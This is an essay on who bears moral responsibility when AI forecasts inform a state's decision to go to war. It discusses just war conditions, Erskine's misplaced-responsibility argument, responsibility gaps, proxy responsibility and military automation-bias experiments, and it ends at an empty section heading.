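# Moral responsibility when AI informs the decision to go to war

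## The moral conditions for going to war and where AI enters the decision

Just war theory is the part of moral philosophy that deals with when a state may go to war and how it may fight once it has. Theorists call the conditions for going to war *jus ad bellum* and the rules for fighting *jus in bello*. They separate the two because soldiers can follow the rules in a war their government had no right to start.

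Governments already use artificial intelligence to gather and sort intelligence, and many scholars expect leaders to rely on it more directly when they decide whether to attack. Philosophers disagree about who would be responsible for an unjust war that began with an AI forecast. Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, holds that leaders and states would still be responsible but would wrongly feel that they were not. Others argue that in some cases nobody would be responsible. More hopeful writers think better information from AI could keep states out of unjust wars.

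### What a leader has to know

The just war tradition is centuries old and its lists of conditions vary, but most include the same six, and on the usual view a war has to meet all six.

Just cause is the most important moral condition for going to war. Since 1945 most theorists have read it narrowly, as defence of one's own state or another against aggression, though from the 1970s a growing number added the protection of people abroad from mass killing. International law is close to the narrow reading. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A leader whose country is already under attack mainly has to identify the attacker, which can be hard when the attack comes through computer networks. Before an attack, the leader has to predict what another government will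 do, which requires judging its intentions as well as its forces. States and lawyers dispute whether Article 51 ever permits striking before an expected attack. Those who accept some anticipatory self-defence generally want the attack to be imminent, so the leader also has to predict when it will come.

Two of the conditions, legitimate authority and right intention, require hardly any prediction. Legitimate authority means that the body making the decision has the right to make it, so a prime minister has to know whether the constitution requires a vote in parliament, or whether the case needs UN Security Council approval. Right intention means that the government fights for the just cause and does not use it as cover for another aim, such as taking territory. To meet this condition, leaders must be honest about their own motives. No forecast can settle what those motives are, although a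 convenient forecast can give a government with other motives a pretext for war.

The other three conditions require predictions, including predictions about what would happen if the state did not go to war. To satisfy last resort, a leader must judge that no less harmful means would achieve the same end, for example because the other side would ignore a warning or endure sanctions. Once the bombing starts, nobody can find out whether that judgment was correct. Proportionality in *jus ad bellum* concerns the war as a whole, while a separate *jus in bello* rule covers single attacks. The harm the war does must not outweigh the good it achieves, so the leader has to estimate how many people will die on all sides, how long the fighting will last and whether it will spread, and then compare that with what would happen if the state held back. To judge whether there is a reasonable prospect of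 success, the leader needs a forecast of the military outcome and a definite idea of what would count as success.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that decisions to start a war depend on assessments of threats, adversaries' likely actions, and the consequences of acting or not acting. AI looks useful here because systems trained on large amounts of past data are built to find patterns and make predictions of roughly this kind.

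### A system that acts and a system that advises

AI could enter the decision in two ways. The first is automated self-defence, in which a system detects what it classifies as an attack and responds without waiting for a person. That response may start a war. Erskine and Miller's examples are automatic retaliation for a cyberattack and a clash between rival states' uncrewed submarines. The lawyer Ashley Deeks describes a version of the submarine case in which one vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning, and the encounter escalates. Nobody in this scenario decides to go to war during the encounter, although someone decided earlier to deploy the vehicle.

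A decision-support system gives forecasts, assessments or recommendations to people, who then decide. Most of the philosophical debate is about this second kind of system. It raises the harder question about responsibility, because a person with full authority makes the decision but may be relying on output they cannot check.

Governments have largely ruled out letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul, which includes a similar demand, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle that November. But a president who gives the order after reading an assessment written largely by AI may well have kept all these pledges. Erskine and Miller therefore doubt that a "human in the loop" is enough,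 because the leader may endorse outputs that he or she can neither understand nor audit. A president could also receive competing AI-generated assessments during a crisis, since the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence. Outside the nuclear field, negotiators have rarely discussed limits on AI in decisions to go to war.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart. Ministers with five minutes to accept or reject a recommendation formally make the decision, but their position is similar to that of people who switched on an automatic system and walked away.

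### The cabinet case

In a hypothetical case, a government runs a system that forecasts attacks using satellite images, intercepted messages and records of past wars. The system forecasts that a neighbouring state will attack within 72 hours. The cabinet accepts the forecast and orders a strike on the neighbour's airfields, which kills people and starts a war between the two states. It later emerges that the neighbour had not planned an attack.

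The cabinet may have met some of the six conditions. We can suppose that it had the legal authority to act, and the ministers sincerely meant to defend their country. The strike may even have achieved its military aim of putting the airfields out of action by morning. But there was no just cause, because the forecast was wrong about the other government's plans, and the same error led the ministers to misjudge last resort and proportionality. They thought they had only 72 hours, so talks looked pointless and the strike looked like a last resort. When they weighed proportionality, they counted the lives they would save by stopping the attack, when in fact they would save none.

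Real warning signs can be just as ambiguous. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how China held large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office, while governments in the region watched for signs of escalation. It cautions that as AI spreads through warning systems, a warning may arrive before anybody understands it. Keeping the systems under human control would not by itself prevent that.

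### Duty, blame and excuse

"Responsibility" in this debate can mean either a duty or blame, and the two are easily confused. Before the strike, the ministers have a duty to make sure that the conditions for war hold, which includes asking what the forecast is based on and looking for evidence against it. After the strike, people ask whether the ministers deserve blame. Both senses apply only to a moral agent, a being or body that can deliberate and act on reasons. Erskine counts most states as moral agents in their own right, alongside their leaders.

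Whether a cabinet did its duty and how much blame it deserves are separate questions. A cabinet might question the forecast as thoroughly as anyone could in three days, find nothing wrong with it, and start an unjust war without deserving much blame. Another might accept the forecast without reading it and, by luck, strike a neighbour that really was about to attack. It would have failed in its duty even though its war had a just cause.

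Justification also differs from excuse. A justified act is one that the agent was permitted to do, all things considered. An excused act was wrong, but something about the agent's situation, such as unavoidable ignorance or coercion, removes or reduces the blame. If the cabinet's strike was wrong but excused, the neighbour may defend itself and has a strong claim to compensation afterwards. If the strike was justified, the right to self-defence and the claim to compensation are at least harder to establish.

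Philosophers who tie justification to the facts will say that the strike was wrong, since no attack was coming, and that the ministers can at most be excused. Those who tie it to the available evidence can say that a false but well-supported forecast might justify the strike. Both groups need to know whether the ministers' belief was reasonable. The case as described does not settle that, because it leaves open how reliable the system had been, what the ministers knew about it and what they did to check.

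International law offers a rough parallel. A brief by Deeks in Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, considers errors in the use of force that arise when AI systems are poorly trained, when another state has poisoned their data, or when two systems interact in ways nobody intended. Deeks thinks such an error will probably put the state in breach of international law, unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or some other recognised circumstance removes the wrongfulness. She adds that the law is still at an early stage. On this account a reasonable mistake removes the legal wrong itself, whereas a moral philosopher might say that it removes only the blame. She advises defence ministries to write into their contracts a right to see the data, training and limits of the systems they buy, and to secure those systems against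 tampering. A government that skipped these steps would find it harder to argue that its mistake was reasonable.

### How the debate arose

For years most work on military AI dealt with its use in combat, especially autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". In 2019 Deeks and two other lawyers, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, published an article on how machine learning might affect states' decisions to use force, covering both automated responses and advice to leaders. The philosophical debate grew mainly out of a research project that Erskine led from 2022 to 2025 at the Australian National University, funded by the Australian Department of Defence. She and Steven Miller of Harvard convened workshops there in June 2023 and July 2024, and the researchers tried out their recommendations on senior Australian officials.

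The project produced two special issues of academic journals. Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* introduced the first, a set of thirteen articles in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, in June 2024. The second, in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, has an introduction from January 2026 and thirteen research articles by political scientists, lawyers, engineers, philosophers and others. A conference roundtable in June 2026, BISA's *Computer Says “War”?*, marked the project's final stage.

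The editors organised the work around four worries. Machines may behave differently from the human decision makers an adversary expects to face. People may defer to computer outputs and lose the habit of judging for themselves. A state may be unable to explain a decision that rests on an opaque system. Finally, the systems may change the organisations that adopt them. The editors also maintain that states will inevitably use AI directly in decisions on war, and soon. Their main reasons are the spread of AI in other fields and states' fear of falling behind their rivals, but the project's research started from this claim and did not establish it.

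### What governments are known to do

In January 2026 Erskine and Miller wrote that AI contributes to decisions on war indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, and they called their own prediction of more direct use "speculative". Some groups have tried using AI to forecast attacks. Contractors working with US special forces built a model to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, where the war had already begun. Rhombus Power, a consultancy, says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though this is the company's account of its own product.

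AI's indirect influence on the decision to go to war is certainly growing. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, rejecting any wait for a risk-free approach: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." The CIA's conclusions go to the president, whether or not the president uses an AI system.

An incident in 2026 came close to the cabinet case. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air, according to the passages of CNN's report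 reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked harder at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One anonymous source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and the plan to intercept a ship was some way short of a government deciding to attack China. The episode does show how an AI error in an ordinary intelligence report can start a military operation before anyone asks where the claim came from.

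There is far more evidence on targeting. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An AFP story published by Space War, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that Maven enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools also helped to synthesise intelligence and plan the strikes. This evidence concerns how the United States fought. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory.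 That question is part of judging the prospect of success, which a leader has to do before the war begins.

Whether anyone consulted AI about the decision to attack Iran is a separate question. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* raises the subject of AI in strategic decisions, but no government has publicly documented using AI this way. Donald Trump told *Time* in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, saying "It's a decision that a president has to make" (Good Morning America, 2026). His remark rules out letting AI give the order but not letting it advise him. Because governments deliberate about war in secret, outsiders would probably not know if it did.

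## Erskine's argument that states and leaders will misplace their responsibility

Erskine worries about a president who gives the order to go to war, but on a machine's advice. She expects the president, and the state as a whole, to be tempted to think that some of the responsibility now lies with the system. She calls this misplaced responsibility, which means assigning duty or blame to something that cannot bear it.

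### States as moral agents

Erskine's argument starts with states. Since 2001 she has argued that some organisations, which she calls institutional moral agents, can have duties and deserve blame in their own right. To qualify, an organisation needs an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities and that lasts as members come and go. It needs a conception of itself as a unit and some means of turning group decisions into action. It also needs a decision procedure that lets it examine its own reasons and that can commit it to a course some or even all of its members do not favour.

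That last requirement may sound odd, but Philip Pettit, one of the philosophers Erskine draws on, has shown how a group can decide on something most of its members reject. Suppose three ministers vote separately on whether there is a just cause and whether war is the last resort, and will go to war if both votes pass. The first votes yes on both. The second accepts the cause but thinks talks could still work. The third thinks talks are hopeless but sees no just cause. Both votes pass two to one, so the cabinet goes to war, although two of the three ministers think the war would be unjust.

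Most states meet these criteria, as do many companies and campaigning organisations. A failed state and an informal "coalition of the willing" do not, because neither has a procedure for deciding as one body. Blame for what such a coalition does therefore falls on the states in it.

She also holds that waging war is necessarily a corporate act. A soldier acting alone can shoot someone, but it takes a state to gather the intelligence, move the army and direct all of it to one purpose. Blaming only the president for an unjust war therefore leaves out the state's responsibility. Individuals are still responsible for their own contributions, and Erskine expects more of a head of government, who has privileged intelligence and commands the armed forces, than of most people. Following the just war theorist Michael Walzer, she also assigns duties to the citizens of democracies, including a duty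 to protest against unjust wars.

### Why a machine does not qualify

Erskine accepts that if a state can be a moral agent without being conscious, then a lack of consciousness cannot be what disqualifies a computer. Her test for machines rests on a principle she set out in an earlier talk, that a judgement of responsibility has to fit the capacities and limits of its target. She argues that machines lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to examine one's own plans and preferences and change them for reasons of one's own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and fire at targets by itself, is autonomous only in a weak sense, because it reacts and cannot reconsider. Until a machine can genuinely choose to do otherwise, its plans belong to the people who built it and use it.

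In 2024 Erskine wrote that no existing system passed this test, and she left open whether one ever could. Erskine and Miller agreed in January 2026, writing that language models only appear to deliberate and to reflect on themselves. But Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that systems like ChatGPT already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Even if they are right, that would not settle whether these systems pass Erskine's test, because small children have intentions too and nobody treats them as full moral agents.

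Erskine's test, whether a machine can evaluate and revise the code and algorithms that people gave it, is less clear than it looks. No human can rewrite their own brain, and a language model's behaviour comes mostly from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A fairer test would be whether the system can weigh its aims and drop those it judges to be bad. It is hard to say what evidence would show that a model had done this rather than just produced text about doing it.

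Erskine and Miller also say that language models simply predict the next symbol and so "always make things up". That understates current models, which companies also train to reach correct answers. But the argument about responsibility does not depend on this claim, because a forecasting system could be right nine times in ten and still not be something anyone could sensibly blame.

### How a leader comes to feel "off the moral hook"

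Because machine-learning systems are opaque, leaders often cannot check an answer, yet it looks authoritative, partly because the systems work so fast and on so much data. Erskine expects people to respond with automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. (She treats the false certainty that a forecast can lend to the case for war as a separate risk, "predicted permissibility".)

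A person can accept an answer without disowning responsibility for it. To connect the two, Erskine relies on Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation. Cummings argued that people tend to see an automated system as an independent agent, and that this creates a "moral buffer" that lets them distance themselves ethically from their actions.

Erskine illustrates the argument with the Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret designed for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. It finds and tracks targets by itself, but an operator has to enter a password and then authorise the shot, so formally a person decides. However, an operator who accepts whatever target the turret picks may come to feel like someone carrying out instructions. Erskine expects the same of leaders who use AI when deciding whether to go to war. They might feel that the system bears all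 of the responsibility, or that they share it with the system. Either way they feel "off the moral hook", as Erskine and Miller put it, although nobody else has taken on the responsibility. Erskine thinks this can happen to a whole institution as well as to the individuals in it.

Erskine herself concludes that the leader's responsibility grows. She argues that when several agents deliberately bring about something that none could achieve alone, each remains responsible for their part, and sharing responsibility does not reduce it. So even a leader who mistook the system for a moral agent would have no reason to feel less responsible. And because AI extends what leaders and states can learn and foresee, we should expect more of them. For example, a government that can search a million intercepted messages in an hour has less excuse for missing the one that contradicted the forecast.

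This is convincing where the government really has the extra capacity. But a system that nobody can check may give a leader more answers without improving their understanding, and Erskine's own point about opacity suggests that this will be common. In such cases the extra responsibility seems to attach to the earlier decision to buy the system and rely on it.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, agrees that the humans who decide on force remain fully responsible, but warns against treating the refusal to use AI as the safe option. A commander who turns down a more precise AI tool to keep a clear conscience may be accepting harm that the tool would have prevented.

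### What she would do about it

Erskine recommended four remedies in her policy report. Political and military leaders should learn how the systems work, so that they treat the outputs as guesses from data. Governments should state that responsibility for going to war stays with leaders and with the relevant executive and legislative bodies. Designers should avoid making the systems seem human and should build in warnings and reminders of who is deciding. The Super aEgis II happens to do something like this, since its warning to intruders ends "or we'll shoot!", and the "we" includes the operator. Finally, Erskine wants new international norms, "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", on whether, when and how states may use AI in judgements about starting a war.

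In the same report, the sociologist Jenny Davis recommends including senior officers and intelligence specialists among the core decision makers, with enough technical training to question the system's output. This may do more than a warning label. Education and design can help leaders who misunderstand the system, but they will not stop a leader who understands it from blaming it for convenience.

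### Institutional atrophy

Erskine and Davis have extended this argument from what states believe about their responsibility to whether they can act on it. They fear "institutional atrophy", in which a state that relies on AI gradually loses the ability to examine and correct its own decisions.

Their example of that ability is the UK's Iraq Inquiry. Britain joined the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced a public inquiry in 2009, and it reported in 2016 under its chair, Sir John Chilcot. It found that the war was not a last resort, because the government had not exhausted the peaceful alternatives, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how the national security bodies handle information and advice, and how they adjust a strategy that is going wrong. Erskine and Davis value the inquiry because a state judged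 its own past decision by the norms on going to war and set about changing its procedures. They do not claim that the reforms were perfect or will prevent another unjust war.

They give four reasons why AI could make this harder. New systems would reroute information and break existing chains of command and accountability, at least until officials drew new ones. Some steps in a decision would become impossible to reconstruct, because even a model's developers often cannot explain a particular output. Deference to AI could become routine, for instance if a ministry cut the time for checking forecasts and later dropped the checks. And because models learn from past records, they would add to the resistance to change that every bureaucracy already has.

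Reconstruction is the most serious problem for an inquiry like Chilcot's. Investigators could ask ministers why they believed a forecast, but might not be able to find out what the forecast was based on. They could, however, rerun an archived model with one input changed and see whether it still predicted an attack, which they cannot do with a minister's decision in 2003. That would not fully explain the model, and it would only work if the government had kept both the model and the data.

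Erskine and Davis call their analysis preliminary and offer it as a framework for later research. They give no case in which AI has damaged a state's capacity to learn. They claim only that institutional learning is necessary, though not sufficient, for a state to internalise norms of restraint in war. A state that had stopped learning might still stay out of an unjust war because it expected to lose.

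### Do officers defer to machines?

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls unmitigated automation bias the main danger when people and machines work together, but recent experiments with military personnel are more reassuring.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9%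 of trials and the public in 9.0%.

Those figures make both groups look better than they were, because they seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, but the model adjusts for that.

The researchers also measured the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice. They report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, but these figures are probably far too high. They counted 516 cadet trials, which is about the number of easy trials with AI advice in the whole experiment, so the cadet figure appears to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. As an example of how algorithm aversion can kill, Kahn and colleagues cite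 the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what they describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but a cabinet would often have to take the supplier's word for it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A government would probably trust the consistent system more.

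An Israeli team, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, built a replica of a real targeting system and found that soldiers trusted it less than they trusted people (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). The team ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Soldiers' reluctance to approve a strike also does not show that they can spot a false recommendation.

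The Australian Army Research Centre reports similar results from simulations in which participants faced moral choices about lethal force. The results suggest that people do not always give weight to an AI tool's data, although most researchers assume they will.

None of these participants was deciding whether to start a war. Lushenko (2026) comes closer in *AI, trust, and the war room*, with an October 2023 survey experiment on AI in strategic decisions, conducted among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. According to his summary in Erskine's policy report, the officers generally trusted AI, but their trust depended on factors such as non-lethal use, precision, human oversight and regulation, especially at the international level. The experiment measured the officers' stated attitudes and did not test whether they would catch a faulty forecast.

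The experiments make it harder to claim that trained people will accept a machine's output without question. They provide little evidence about the moral buffer, because the researchers measured whether people followed advice, not how responsible they felt afterwards. A minister can distrust a forecast before the war and still blame it when the war goes badly. Deference can also come from rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who set them. This is close to what Erskine and Davis mean by automation bias in an institution, and no experiment on individuals can rule it out.

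### Objections and replies

Many philosophers deny that a state is a moral agent. They argue that only people deliberate and feel guilt, and that blaming "the state" either spreads the blame to citizens who opposed the war or lets ministers escape it. The second problem ought to trouble Erskine, since the state could become a scapegoat, as she fears computers will.

Erskine can reply that she requires a body to be able to examine its reasons and act on them, not to have feelings, and that human beings do this imperfectly too. Blaming the state also doesn't excuse the minister, who is still responsible for his or her own part. The case of the three ministers also supports her, although a critic can say that the ministers who accepted that voting rule are responsible for what it produces. If the objection succeeded, individual leaders could still misplace their responsibility, but she would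 have to give up the idea that a state can do so in addition to the people in it.

A different objection is that none of this is new. Even without AI, leaders have always relied on intelligence reports they could not check, and after 2003 politicians in Washington and London blamed faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving soldiers cost civilian lives, and the assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed the civilians. After this advice, 48.8% of the cadets with the robot and 47.6% of those with the human changed their answer. When the assistant then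 recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The sample was small and no group went without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, but the result gives no sign that a machine is harder to resist than a person. The West Point cadets also switched at nearly the same rate for AI advisers (6.5%) as for human ones (6.1%).

Erskine can grant all this, because her argument does not depend on leaders deferring more to a machine than to an analyst. An analyst who writes a careless report is a moral agent, and so, on Erskine's account, is the agency behind it. A leader who blames them is at least blaming someone who can answer for the report. The leader can also ask the analyst how sure she is and why.

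The difference is smaller than it first appears, because there are people behind an AI forecast too. The false report about the Chinese ship, for instance, came from an analyst who had used a chatbot. Leaders will often be able to blame such an analyst, or the company that supplied the system, and sometimes they will be right to. To show that AI makes the problem worse, Erskine would need evidence that these people are harder to find, or easier to forget, when the answer comes from a machine. She also assumes that someone is always responsible, which those who believe in responsibility gaps deny.

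## Whether relying on AI can leave nobody responsible for a war

A responsibility gap exists when it would be unfair to blame anyone for a serious wrong. Some philosophers think that machines that learn will produce such gaps. If they are right, a cabinet that starts an unjust war because of a machine's false forecast might not be to blame.

### The argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in an article about learning machines in general. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about military robots that would choose their own targets. Their shared reasoning runs roughly like this:

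1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns behaves in ways that its makers and users cannot fully control or predict.
3. So if the machine's unexpected behaviour causes a wrong, it is unfair to blame its makers or users.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

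The first premise is close to common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* ties responsibility to voluntary actions, and most philosophers add that the person must have been able to know the action's consequences. Erskine agrees with the fourth premise, at least about present systems.

Matthias thought societies would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. Sparrow went further and argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use these robots at all. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens sum up his worry that the robots would be independent enough for us to deny responsibility for what they do, but too unlike us to be blamed for it.

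### What changes when a cabinet decides

Sparrow's robot picks its target after the commander has released it. The system in the cabinet case only produced a forecast, and the ministers had to decide what to do about it. They had the forecast in front of them, so they did not need to predict the system's output. They could have waited a day, asked for evidence from another source, or moved their own aircraft out of reach instead of bombing the neighbour's. They also knew that a strike would kill people and that forecasts are sometimes wrong. The second premise, which is the main support for the argument about weapons, therefore gives much weaker support here.

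The ministers controlled the strike but didn't know that the forecast was false, so there could again be a gap in responsibility. Suppose the developers tested the system properly and told the government how often it was wrong. Suppose also that the intelligence staff checked the data for tampering and looked for signs that the neighbour was not preparing an attack, and that the ministers questioned the staff for two days and found no weakness. If they all relied on one another reasonably, each has an excuse, and nobody is to blame for starting an unjust war.

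Even a careful policy could produce such wars at a predictable rate. Suppose a government strikes only when its system puts the probability of an attack at 90% or more, and those probabilities are accurate. Up to one in ten of its strikes will hit a neighbour that had no plan to attack, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. But somebody chose the 90% threshold, knowing roughly how often this would happen. If the threshold was too low, that person can fairly be blamed, even though no single strike was anyone's mistake.

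Relying on such a system also seems hard to justify, because surprise attacks by one state on another are rare. A defence ministry would have few cases to test the system on, many of them from other regions and older wars, whereas a hospital can check a diagnostic system against thousands of confirmed diagnoses. A cabinet that bombs its neighbour on the advice of a system tested so little, with little other evidence, has probably been reckless, in which case there is no responsibility gap. This suggests that gaps will be less common in decisions to start a war than in fields where there is better evidence that AI systems are reliable.

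### Careful analysts make mistakes too

If a team of careful human analysts had given the same false warning, the war would have been just as unjust and might also have been nobody's fault. Most people would call that a terrible mistake and not think it needed a new theory. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has made a similar comparison between the mistakes of autonomous weapons and those of humans. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, describes the gap that worries lawyers, which is that an accident with military AI is not a war crime if nobody had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires.

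Heller's comparison is a good one, and it means that a machine opens a new gap in responsibility only when it makes an error that would have been careless in a person. For example, a system might mistake lorries bringing in the harvest for a military convoy because both leave similar traces in satellite images. An analyst who did that would be at fault, but the system cannot be, and ministers who saw only its conclusion may have had no way to spot the error. Even then, the people who installed the system should have known that such systems sometimes make mistakes no trained analyst would, and should have put an analyst where she could catch them.

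In her brief for Erskine's policy report, Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's. She advises states not to replace people with AI systems unless the systems are more accurate.

### Where this differs from misplaced responsibility

After the war, a minister might say "the system told us they were about to attack". Erskine's view is that the minister is still responsible and is wrongly attributing that responsibility to the system, whereas the gap view allows that the minister may be right to deny responsibility. The minister's statement would be the same either way, so the only way to settle the question is to find out what the minister knew and could have checked.

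The two views also call for different remedies. Erskine wants to teach leaders how the systems work and remind them that the decision is theirs. That would help a minister who has forgotten her responsibility, but if there is a real gap in responsibility, it would only make people feel guilty for something they could not have known.

*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee automated systems, bears on both views. It studied a support system that restricted what overseers could do, focusing especially on cases where the system was wrong. Participants' judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change between conditions. This is some evidence against the idea that people pass their responsibility to the machine, though no participant was deciding whether to go to war. A system that removes options does also reduce the user's control. If a cabinet's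 system showed only three military responses and left out negotiation, the first premise of the gap argument would start to matter again.

### Naming someone in advance

Mitja Sienknecht, of the European University Viadrina in Germany, accepts that there is a responsibility gap in decisions to go to war and wants to fill it. She argues that the gap arises because AI systems are opaque and because so many people contribute to the decision that no one person seems responsible for it. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue that organisations often overlook the "integrators" who fit an AI system into a ministry or an army. Integrators work between the developers and the users and need to understand both.

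Sienknecht's remedy is "proxy responsibility", which she defines in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* as one actor taking responsibility for decisions made by another actor, or by a machine, that cannot be responsible for them. She had already argued in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) that machines with more autonomy need a denser web of such arrangements around them.

She would set this up through an AI oversight body that would advise the people deciding on war. According to her brief in Erskine's report, it would sit within the military's structure, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. Its members would include lawyers, ethicists, technical experts, people from civil society, developers, integrators and decision makers. This list doesn't settle which of them would answer for a war. In the cabinet case, it might be the official who certified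 the system, the head of the oversight body, or the minister who presented the forecast. The body would have to settle that before the crisis, because afterwards everyone would have a reason to blame someone else.

Champagne and Tonkens propose something simpler, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough standing agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever the machine does.

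Agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy in the ordinary sense. If I guarantee your loan and you stop paying, I owe the bank the money, but I have not been dishonest. In the same way, a defence minister who accepted responsibility for the forecasting system could owe the neighbouring state an explanation, an apology and her resignation. She would be answerable for the war, but whether she was guilty of anything would still depend on what she did and knew.

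Besides supplying someone to resign, proxy responsibility can prevent some gaps by giving people duties they would not otherwise have had. Once the minister has signed, checking the system is her job, and she can no longer say she thought somebody else was doing it. If she fails to check, she deserves blame in the full sense. But proxy responsibility cannot close the gap if the proxy does everything right and the forecast is still false. Sienknecht concedes, in *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), that "a substitute is never as good as the original" and that an institutional answer has its own risks.

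One risk is that the proxy becomes a scapegoat. AIhub describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a position in an organisation that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A technical adviser with no power to stop the strike would fit that description, and ministers could then blame a person as well as a machine. This is a serious problem for Sienknecht's proposal because the body she describes is advisory. A proxy ought to have the authority to keep a forecast from reaching the cabinet, or at least to insist that ministers hear the proxy's objections before they vote.

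Sarah Logan, another contributor to Erskine's project, looks for a way to hold people accountable after a decision to go to war. Governments normally leave records of how they made such decisions, but AI may replace some of those records with outputs that nobody can explain. According to Erskine and Miller, Logan proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law so that investigators could apportion accountability without complete records or certainty about what happened. This would help when someone was at fault but the proof is missing, though not when nobody was at fault.

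### Blaming the state

If states are moral agents, as Erskine holds, the state itself might be to blame even when every official has an excuse. Suppose one office bought the forecasting system, another tested it on old wars and a third ran it. All three did their jobs well, but nobody was assigned to check whether the system could distinguish an exercise from an invasion. The state had a kind of control over this that no single official had, because it could have organised its offices differently.

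The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* makes a similar point about Britain's infected blood scandal, in which patients received contaminated blood products. Many doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes, and the institute thinks it is right to hold many of them responsible. But blaming only individuals could miss the failures that an inquiry called systemic. The prime minister and the head of the health service in England apologised on behalf of the state and the service.

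The reply that the state itself is to blame works well when its government was badly organised. But a well-organised state that still got a false forecast has the same excuse as its ministers. Philosophers who deny that a state can deserve blame would reject the reply altogether.

### Philosophers who deny the gap or its importance

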